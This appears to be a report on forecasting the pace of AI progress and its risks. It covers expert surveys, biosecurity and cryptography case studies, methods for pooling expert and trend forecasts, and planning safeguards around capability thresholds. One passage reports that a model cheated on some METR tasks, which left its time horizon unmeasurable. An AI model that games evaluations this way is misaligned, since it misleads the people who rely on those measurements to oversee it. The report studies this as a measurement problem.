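Perhaps no individual expert held such a view. The participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. If specialists in every field think their own field is somewhat dangerous, the combined averages can imply a far more dangerous world than any of them expects.

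### Who answered, and what counted as a catastrophe

The team invited 826 people from its own database and colleagues' recommendations, and one in five completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, lists staff of government AI safety institutes, professors, policymakers and risk managers from financial companies among the participants.

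People who choose to work on AI risk probably worry about it more than other experts do, and those who nominate themselves for an expert panel may worry even more. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

The team may also have raised the figures by reporting means, whereas the LEAP surveys mostly report medians. If four in five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the rest put it at 42%, the mean is 10% but the median is 2%. The experts did disagree sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes.

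The definition of catastrophe is also very broad. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, yet it counts the same as a million deaths, which would be a far greater disaster. The scale also describes a loss of $100 billion as "economic collapse", and an expert who went by those words might have given a much lower probability than one who went by the dollar figure.

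The team first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. This left no level for a loss of $50 billion, which is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

Nobody can score these forecasts yet because the five-year period they cover ends in 2030. Even then, people may disagree about whether AI caused a given loss or whether privacy has collapsed.

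### Biology: test scores and laboratory work

Forecasts about a single, well-defined disaster are easier to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3%. At that annual rate, the chance over five years is about 1.5%, compared with the 21% that the MIT panel gave for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the MIT category covers many other kinds of attack, but the gap shows how much an estimate depends on which events it includes.

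The median expert raised the estimate to 1.5% a year if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025. The forecasters were at least five years too late, much like the survey respondents who doubted that OpenAI would raise its rating for weapons risk. By their own estimates, they should have raised the annual risk fivefold at once.

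The experts also thought that safeguards would work well. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures would remove about 90% of the added risk.

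An AI company can tighten its restrictions before it releases a model, but legislators may need years to pass screening laws in every major economy. Anyone who relied on the forecasts would have expected to have more than five years for this, but had a few months at most. The problem in this case was mainly surprise, because legislators who had foreseen o3's result could have started earlier.

A high test score, however, does not show that AI helps people in a laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned them either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, some without biosecurity restrictions.

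| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI, and the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off. After learning the results, 65 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

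The two studies suggest that AI's knowledge of virology improved faster than its usefulness to novices. A trend in test scores can therefore exaggerate how fast a hazard is growing. But if the two groups were about equal in size, roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It also used models from the summer of 2025, when the longest time horizons were a few hours at most rather than a working week.

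Most forecasters still expected AI to become more helpful. Their median forecast was a 7% success rate if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030. If a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they would put the risk of an outbreak in 2028 at 0.7%.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Cryptography protects bank payments and private messages by forcing an eavesdropper to solve a mathematical problem that would take impossibly long. AI systems became much better at mathematics in 2026, and their developers began to find that some of these problems were easier than cryptographers had thought.

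The early results had little practical effect. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature method, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher, but neither attack affected any system in use.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models.

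*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that this work was going much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company agreed. AFP took the joint statement to mean that Anthropic and OpenAI were still running such tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

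The remedy is to replace the old cryptography, and governments expected that to take years. According to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*, an executive order in 2026 moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Anthropic and OpenAI had also expected to finish several years from now but now aim for the first half of 2027.

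A rich technology company can therefore compress several years of work into months, but others can't easily do the same. Chris Hickman, a security executive quoted by Free Press Journal, warns that organisations with few resources and operators of critical infrastructure may struggle to move fast enough. The NSA says some protections built into hardware are difficult or impossible to update, so owners may have to buy new equipment, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

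For secrets, the work has to finish even earlier than the formula above suggests. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A medical record that must stay private for ten years needs the new encryption ten years before anyone can break the old kind. If AI brings that date forward by five years, adversaries will be able to read five more years of intercepted records, which nobody can re-encrypt.

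This case is good evidence that some safeguards take years and that the time available can shrink suddenly, but it does not show any harm so far. US agencies stated on 2 December that recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, and they have not reported that anyone has broken the encryption in use. Progress in quantum computing also added to the agencies' urgency, so AI is only part of the reason for the shorter timetables.

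The world was also better prepared because cryptographers, fearing quantum computers, had already designed replacements without knowing when such machines would arrive. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to get good at finding weaknesses, because the move to new methods was already under way. If AI finds the flaws now, engineers can avoid building them into systems that will last for decades.

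AI may weaken the replacements too. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. The company is now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Cryptographers who reviewed the work considered it very far from a practical attack, and one of them, Christopher Peikert, said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves.

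Other warnings rest on less evidence. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). These companies know the technology well, but some also sell products that customers would buy in response to the warning.

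### If organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI affects the world. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But in their view, a new ability has little effect on a hospital or a bank until its staff spend years reorganising their work around it. If that is right, society has much more time to prepare than one would infer from a chart of time horizons. Problems would appear in a few places first, and people could correct them before they spread.

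Fast progress is not itself a hazard when the harm depends on wide adoption. AI can't put most accountants out of work until most firms have decided to replace them, so governments would have time to respond even if AI capability doubled every three months.

Slow organisational change makes fast AI progress more dangerous when a few people can cause the harm. A small group of criminals can use a new model on the day of its release, without waiting for committees or retraining, while the defence depends on thousands of organisations that change slowly. A company that needs five years to replace its encryption will still need five years even if AI improves faster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a need to prepare. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want institutions to reform.

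Another objection is that AI speeds up defence as well as attack, which challenges the assumption that safeguards fall behind. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is convincing where a fix is easy to install, but much less so where someone has to replace the hardware. It is also partly an argument about who should go fast, since a slowdown that included adversaries would give everyone more time.

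Economic forecasts are a weaker objection to the hazard claim. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey of economists, technology workers and professional forecasters, who expected significant advances in AI by 2030. In the fastest scenarios, they thought US economic growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War while the share of people in the labour force fell. These effects are large, so the survey gives little support to the view that rapid progress would change the economy only moderately. Even moderate growth would not contradict the hazard claim, because growth figures do not measure the chance of an epidemic or a failure of encryption.

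Many experts also expect AI to do more good than harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of spring 2026, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Experts still expected some harm, and 68.4% of them thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

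Such optimism is compatible with the claim that fast progress is hazardous. Someone who believes that AI has a 90% chance of making the country much better off and a 10% chance of causing a disaster could reasonably answer "somewhat positive" and still want AI to advance more slowly if that reduced the chance of disaster to 5%. The survey question asked about AI's overall effect and did not mention pace.

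The institute's median forecast of life expectancy in 2100 is ten years higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. This is evidence against treating speed only as a danger, because a slowdown could shorten many people's lives. It does not show that rapid progress is safe, since a median forecast does not measure the worst outcomes. An expert could think longer lives are the most likely result and still think a catastrophe is twice as likely if AI advances rapidly.

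## Methods that combine expert judgement with trend data

A government deciding when to start building a safeguard that takes two years to complete needs an estimate of how fast AI will improve. Expert panels have mostly underestimated progress, and measured trends have sped up without warning, so forecasters have looked for ways to correct one with the other.

Researchers can show panellists a trend and ask them to justify any departure from it, or average the panel's forecast with a projection of the trend. They can also ask how a near-term result would change a long-term forecast, build a model of what drives progress, or map the milestones that would come before an important event. Only averaging has a long record, mostly on short-range questions about world politics. Researchers have used conditional questions and models of AI progress for only a few years, so the long-range forecasts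 cannot be checked yet. Asking panellists to justify departures from a trend and mapping milestones are still mostly proposals.

In April 2026 Gopal Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the field in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The researchers directed AI models to draft most of the text, then checked and revised it. They did not search the literature systematically, so the review is more useful as a guide to gaps in the field than as a complete account of it.

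### Starting from the trend

Suppose an organiser had tried the first method in April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. Panellists would have seen that a four-month doubling time implied about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Each would have said how far above or below that figure they expected the record to be, given a reason, and named evidence that would show whether the reason was right. They could have revised their answers after reading one another's reasons. The organiser would later have scored both the panel's forecasts and the unadjusted trend. If the panel's adjustments made forecasts worse over many questions, there would be no reason to ask for them.

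The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* combines trend data with judgement. Its writer starts from growth of about tenfold a year and predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Readers can check both the cause and the date of the predicted slowdown.

This method would show when forecasters unintentionally predict a slowdown. LEAP's experts, for example, would have had to explain why a doubling that used to take seven months would soon take more than two years.

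Experts may also know about developments that the trend data don't yet include. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, before LEAP's survey opened, but METR did not publish a time horizon for it until 8 May. Even with a good reason to adjust a forecast, the resulting estimate can be wrong. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos Preview's jump on Anthropic's capability index into a 50% horizon of 87 hours. METR's estimate was about 17 hours, with an upper bound of 55, although its tasks could not measure such long horizons reliably.

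The starting figure still depends on which trend someone chooses, and a seven-month doubling time would have given a much lower one. Panellists may also stay too close to whichever figure they see, as LEAP's panellists may have done with the outdated figure of 2% for AI's share of working hours.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart may be a poor starting point for a forecast. In August 2025, GPT-5's 80% horizon was still within the two-to-30-minute range that Fithian found unusually easy to get through, so extrapolating from the earlier results could overestimate how fast horizons will grow beyond 1.5 hours.

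### Averaging a panel and a projection

To pool two forecasts, an analyst gives each a weight and takes an average. For a quantity that grows by doubling, it makes sense to average the logarithms, which gives:

pooled forecast = panel^(1 − w) × projection^w

Here w is the weight on the projection, from 0 to 1. For the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, the median forecast from LEAP's experts is 3.4 hours. The projection, with 8.4 months left in the year, is:

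1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) = 6.4 hours

With equal weights, the pooled forecast is the geometric mean of the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours and the projection of 6.4 hours, √(3.4 × 6.4), or about 4.7 hours. This is midway between the two, measured in doublings.

| Weight on the projection | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| 0% (panel alone) | 3.4 hours |
| 25% | 4.0 hours |
| 50% | 4.7 hours |
| 75% | 5.5 hours |
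| 100% (projection alone) | 6.4 hours |

METR's latest 80% horizon on its January tasks is 3.1 hours, reported in May for Mythos Preview, but stronger models have come out since. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, lists six models with 50% horizons roughly four to ten times their 80% horizons. At those ratios, the working-week horizons that METR measured in November correspond to 80% horizons of about four to ten hours, slightly wider than the earlier estimate of four to eight hours.

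The panel's forecast is below that range, while the equal-weight pool and the projection are inside it. This favours giving the projection at least some weight, but it isn't a fair test because METR's tasks changed in November, the ratio may not hold for newer models, and anyone choosing weights now already knows roughly how the year went.

The projection also depends on which starting date the analyst uses. The 1.5-hour figure is for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February, but METR added it to its records on 15 April. Counting from the release, about two months earlier, raises the projection to roughly nine hours. That is right for a forecast of what models can do at the end of the year, but too high for a forecast of what METR will have published by then, because METR's results will probably lag behind releases again.

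### Setting the weights by past accuracy

If the two sources make independent errors and neither is biased, the best weight on the projection is:

w = σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²)

The typical error is σ₁ for the panel and σ₂ for the projection, both in doublings. If the panel has usually been off by one doubling and the projection by half a doubling, the projection gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, and the pooled forecast is 5.7 hours.

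This approach works well for some subjects. IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Sarma and colleagues report that its organisers could identify people and methods that did much better than simple baselines. They also cite research on such forecasts, which found that giving more weight to people with good records can improve accuracy substantially. But they say that extending this to long-range questions remains "an open problem".

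There are few past errors in AI forecasting from which to estimate σ₁ and σ₂. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions such as LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics. A quarter of its superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on that benchmark by 2030, well above the median expert's 33%. But after two years in which almost everything went faster than expected, a forecaster who always predicts rapid progress will have an excellent record. The institute would need results from a slower period to distinguish that forecaster from one who can judge when progress will speed up.

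Weighting also does not remove an error that both sources share. If the panel's forecast and the trend projection are both too low, any weighted average of them will be too low as well.

### An update after the May reading

A Bayesian update combines an earlier estimate with new evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. The equal-weight forecast implies that the best models' 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 4.7 hours in 8.4 months, so it should have been about 1.6 hours on 8 May, 18 days after the start. METR's reading that day was 3.1 hours, 0.93 doublings higher.

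The reading has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours, according to Metavert. That interval is 2.07 doublings wide. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard deviations, so the reading has a standard deviation of 0.53 doublings. Suppose the analyst's earlier estimate had a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The analyst should then close this share of the gap:

0.5²/(0.5² + 0.53²) = 0.47

The estimate for early May rises by 0.47 × 0.93, or 0.44 doublings, to about 2.2 hours. If growth continues at the pooled rate, the end-of-year forecast rises by the same factor, from 4.7 hours to 6.3.

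The standard deviation of 0.5 doublings is a judgement, and the forecast depends on it. An analyst more confident in the earlier estimate might use 0.25, which would raise the forecast only to 5.3 hours, whereas a standard deviation of one doubling would raise it to 7.8 hours.

The update changes the estimated level much more than the estimated growth rate. After 18 days, a seven-month doubling time would give a horizon of 1.59 hours, and a four-month doubling time would give 1.66 hours. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the faster one only from 50% to about 53%. Distinguishing the two rates takes several readings over many months.

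Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes a warning from METR's David Rein about its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." An analyst who ignored the noise in the May reading and restarted the pooled trend from 3.1 hours would have forecast almost nine hours for December. However, if a forecasting question depends on the highest figure METR has published, the analyst should forecast somewhat more than 6.3 hours, because the answer can't fall below 3.1 even if the true horizon in May was 2.2.

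### When both sources come from the same chart

Panellists have usually seen the trends that analysts want to combine with their answers. Witkin writes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly shared METR's chart, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter. LEAP also gives its panellists background information with each question.

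In the example above, the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours is almost exactly what METR's old seven-month doubling time predicts. An analyst who had pooled the panel's forecast with a projection at that rate would have found near-perfect agreement, and might have become very confident in a forecast that now looks too low. If the experts had simply extended METR's trend, their agreement with it would have provided no independent evidence.

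Suppose each source has a typical error of one doubling. If the errors are independent, averaging reduces the typical error to 0.71 doublings, and the 80% interval around 4.7 hours runs from 2.5 to 8.8 hours. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error falls only to 0.95 doublings, and the interval runs from 2.0 to 10.9 hours. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would therefore report too narrow a range.

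Correlation also changes the best weights. With a correlation of ρ, the weight on the projection becomes:

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If the panel's typical error is one doubling, the projection's is half a doubling, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, then the projection's weight is w = 0.75/0.75 = 1. The panel gets no weight because averaging the two can't be more accurate than using the projection alone. A panel is worth consulting only if it knows something that is not already in the trend.

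Organisers can look for such knowledge by recruiting people who work with unreleased models or buy chips, and by asking for their estimates before showing them a projection. If a panellist first sees a projection of 6.4 hours and then answers 5.5, that answer already reflects the trend, so an analyst who pools the two numbers to get 5.9 counts the trend twice. For each panellist, organisers therefore have to choose between asking for an adjustment to the trend and pooling an independent estimate with it.

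Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models, which they call independent. Yet they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. This warning is inconsistent with calling the sources independent, and it weakens their argument.

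### Asking what a result would change

Conditional questions link a forecast that nobody can score for decades to a result that can be measured soon. An organiser asks forecasters for the chance of the near-term result, then for the chance of the long-term outcome if that result occurs and if it doesn't.

Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance that the 80% time horizon will pass 16 hours by the end of 2027. If it does, she thinks AI has a 60% chance of automating AI research by 2035. If it doesn't, she thinks the chance is 20%. Her overall forecast should be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%, or 36%. If she gave 50% when asked directly, her answers contradict one another and she should reconsider at least one of them. At the end of 2027 she should change her forecast to 60% or 20%, unless she has learned something else.

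The gap between the two conditional answers shows how much the measurement would change her forecast. If she had said 37% and 35%, knowing the time horizon would barely affect her forecast for automated research, and the organiser should look for a better indicator. If two experts disagree about 2035 but give the same conditional answers, they disagree about what the time horizon will be in 2027, and they will soon be able to settle that.

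Forecasters have already used such questions. For example, biosecurity experts estimated how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI matched top virologists on a test. METR has also run a pilot study on forecasting what would happen if AI sped up AI research. But when a condition resolves, experts learn only which of their long-range forecasts applies, not whether that forecast is accurate. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on near-term questions was almost unrelated to their views of long-term risk.

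The near-term measurement may also be inconclusive. In June 2026, METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. A question about whether the model would pass 16 hours could therefore have resolved yes or no depending on how it treated cheating, a rule few people would have thought to write down beforehand. METR also skips some models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

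Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask about decisions as well as measurements. A minister learns little from hearing that an event has a 20% chance, because the figure doesn't show whether a policy would change that chance. Organisers could ask for the chance with and without the policy, but they have to word the question carefully. If governments adopt strict rules only when AI already looks dangerous, an expert could reasonably expect more disasters with strict rules than without them, even if the rules prevent some. So organisers should ask what would happen if a government adopted the rules for a reason unrelated to how dangerous AI looks.

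### Modelling the causes

Some forecasters build models to study what happens when AI takes over more of the research that improves it, which a trend line can't show. In these models, computing power, researchers and AI assistance all contribute to progress. The forecasters take some of the inputs from measurements and rely on experts to estimate the rest.

The AI Futures Model comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Users enter figures such as the current doubling time of time horizons, and the model calculates when AI might reach milestones such as a "superhuman AI researcher", which could automate all AI research. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tried two doubling times and left the other settings unchanged. The model put this milestone in July 2027 with a doubling time of two months, and in January 2027 with a doubling time of one month. Neither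 date was a forecast, since the post estimates that the actual doubling time was about three months at the end of 2025.

People can use the same model and still disagree. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. They can compare their inputs to find out which ones cause the disagreement, although using the same model doesn't resolve it.

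One input to these methods is how much AI progress speeds up when researchers become more productive. In an informal poll at Anthropic with 130 responses, staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, calculated that a fourfold gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.75. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it had observed.

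Suppose progress speeds up by a factor of uᵉ when productivity rises by a factor of u. Greenblatt's figures imply that e is about 0.40, and Anthropic's imply about 0.19. With Anthropic's value, a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Both had the same poll, and their conclusions differ only because they used different values of e, which neither could measure directly.

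Later evidence can show that such inputs were wrong. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up from AI of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimates from its investigation at Anthropic imply a speed-up of about 1.8 times, although the lower end of METR's range implies about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario, the 80% time horizon had kept pace with their original model, though not with the faulty curve they published. They say a forecast from their newer model would have fallen between those two. This is encouraging, but it tests only the part of the model that resembles an ordinary trend. The model's most important predictions are about the period after AI automates research, for which there are no data.

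A causal model also inherits any flaws in its measurements. Naam argues that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real tasks that AI can complete. A factor of 100 is nearly seven doublings, which would take more than two years at four months each. *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark times and real working times could differ greatly, but the model can't correct for the gap unless someone measures it.

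Older models have the same difficulty with uncertain inputs. In 2020, Cotra's *Biological Anchors* estimated when developers could afford enough computation to match the human brain, and put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that the same kind of calculation with newer trend data gives about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity vary by several powers of ten, and modest changes in these estimates can move the date by decades. No independent team has systematically reproduced *Biological Anchors* or Tom Davidson's model of how AI would speed up its own development, the best-known model of its kind.

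### Mapping the milestones

Even a good model of overall progress doesn't show officials which abilities to watch for. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose asking experts to find early warning signs, which they call canaries after the birds coal miners used to detect bad air.

Organisers begin by asking experts about what they know first-hand. A machine learning researcher describes the limits of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means progress on A would allow progress on B. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that developers can't avoid on the way to something important.

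One of the paper's examples is AI used to manipulate voters. People who run online influence campaigns might say that their targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a program. Language experts would then work out which abilities a more convincing program needs. If several of these abilities depend on recognising a person's mood, officials should watch for progress in mood recognition.

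Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on AI that matches an average adult at economically useful tasks. They used interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience, but drew the map themselves. From the map, they proposed three abilities as warning signs: representing a situation as separate parts that the system can recombine, storing and reusing knowledge flexibly, and reasoning about things the system can't see, such as another person's intentions. They call the method a prototype and say the only way to judge its accuracy is to try it and track its predictions.

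Their own example shows how hard that would be. On their map, recombinable representations are a prerequisite for mathematical reasoning. AI models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so either they acquired such representations without anyone issuing a warning, or mathematics didn't require them. The map includes no test to determine which is true. A usable version would attach a benchmark and a score to each milestone, so that forecasters could project progress towards it and officials would know when AI had reached it.

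Officials can use a map to decide where to look, which they can't do with a date from a survey or a rising index score. But the map will go out of date as research changes direction, and a warning helps only if the next milestone is some time away. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a good map could also help developers reach dangerous abilities sooner. They still prefer a low threshold for warnings, because missing a milestone that matters is worse than watching a few that turn out not to.

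### What forecasters have yet to test

Nobody can score a forecast of when AGI will arrive until it does, and older predictions give little reason for confidence. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. They recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away to learn which forecasters and methods deserve more weight. They also want independent teams to rebuild the main causal models and look for assumptions that would make them fail.

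Better trend data would help every method, and some of the current data comes from organisations with an interest in the result. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Forecasters who use the scores have to trust that OpenAI didn't train on the problems, though these facts don't show that it did.

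Some tests would take little extra work because LEAP already surveys hundreds of people about questions that resolve within a year or two. Its organisers could show a trend projection to a randomly chosen half of the panel, ask everyone for a forecast and reasons, and compare the two halves once the questions resolve. They could also measure how closely the trend's errors match those of the half that saw no projection, which would give analysts their first real estimate of the correlation they need for pooling.

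## What planners should assume when the pace is uncertain

A long-range plan should treat fast AI development as a hazard wherever an ability may arrive before the safeguard against it is ready. Calling the pace "unpredictable" is less useful, because METR's main estimates of the doubling time run from 3.6 to seven months, and planners can work with that range while allowing for a pace outside it. It is much harder to predict which abilities will appear, so some preparation has to be useful against more than one.

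### Eighteen months of progress

Suppose a safeguard, such as a law that makes sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers, takes 18 months to put in place. In that time, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about sixfold (2^(18/7)). If it doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR measured in November, it grows 32-fold.

Officials who want to finish a safeguard just in time therefore have to start when AI systems are at a sixth of the dangerous level if progress is slow, but at a twenty-third if it is faster. Suppose AI systems can now complete tasks that take a person one working week, and an ability becomes dangerous when they can complete 64-week tasks. Work on the safeguard must then start when systems reach 11-week tasks if the doubling time is seven months, but at just under three weeks if it is four months, when AI may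 still look fairly harmless.

### Three rules for one safeguard

A planner could prepare for the central forecast, prepare for the worst plausible case, or look for measures that work acceptably well in every scenario. In the table, the central forecast is a doubling every four months, and the worst plausible case is a doubling every two months.

To get acceptable results across scenarios, the planner splits the 18 months into a year of cheap preparation, such as drafting the law and testing the screening software, and six months of expensive roll-out. Preparation starts now, and the roll-out starts only once preparation is finished and AI systems can do eight-week tasks, three doublings below the dangerous level.

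| Rule | Doubling every 2 months (dangerous in month 12) | Every 4 months (month 24) | Every 7 months (month 42) | Progress stalls at four-week tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast: start in month 6 | 12 months late | Just in time | 18 months early | Whole safeguard wasted |
| Worst case: start now | 6 months late | 6 months early | 24 months early | Whole safeguard wasted |
| Prepare now, roll out at eight-week tasks | 6 months late | 6 months early | 15 months early | Only the preparation wasted |

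Planning around the central forecast leaves no room for error, and forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Splitting the work gives as much protection as planning for the worst case, and it wastes less if progress is slow or stops. Neither approach closes the six-month gap when progress is fastest. To close it, the planner would also need an emergency measure, such as an agreement by developers to hold back their strongest models until the safeguard is ready.

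Another weakness of planning for the worst case is that nobody knows how fast a pace is still plausible. If task length doubled every month, the ability would arrive in half a year, and even preparations started immediately would be a year late. A pilot study reported by Bengio and colleagues gives a rough idea of how likely very fast progress is. It asked for the chance that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two, and the median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. That threefold speed-up would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 2.3 months, close to the fastest pace in the table.

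Officials can use the British government's five scenarios as a similar test by asking how the DNA law would fare in each. A measure that helps in all five is the easiest to justify. Replacing old cryptography is a good example, because quantum computers also threaten it.

### Why measurements make better triggers than dates

A safeguard scheduled from a forecast can come too late if progress is faster than expected. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to put in place, and officials who expect a seven-month doubling time plan to start work in month 24, so that it is ready when the hazardous ability arrives in month 42. If the true doubling time is four months, the ability arrives in month 24, just as work starts, and people go unprotected for 18 months.

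If the same officials, with the same mistaken forecast, instead agree to start when AI systems reach 11-week tasks, faster progress brings the start forward to about month 14. They still finish late because they allowed too little for progress during the work, but by less than eight months instead of 18. Shortening the work also helps. Over six months, the two doubling times give growth of 1.8-fold and 2.8-fold, so a mistake about the pace matters far less than it does over 18 months.

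An "if-then" commitment requires a company or government to act once AI passes a threshold. Open Philanthropy notes that such commitments are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. Someone who expects a plateau gives up little by signing one. Open Philanthropy adds that the commitments rely on accurate evaluations.

### When the measure fails

Once a benchmark is too easy for the best models, or saturated, officials may be unable to tell whether AI has reached the threshold. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, there would be only 4.5 doublings in the full 18 months. If a safeguard had been due to start at 16 hours, one official could have argued that AI had already reached that level and another that it was still about six months away.

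Saturation is especially awkward for AI companies' own safety policies. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by setting an upper bound on the risk, which a saturated test can't provide. Its suggestions include testing models on unsolved problems. A simpler precaution is to decide beforehand what to do when the measurement is unclear. For example, work could start when the upper end of the interval passes the threshold, or when the benchmark can no longer provide an upper bound. This will cause some false starts, which are acceptable if the first stage requires few resources.

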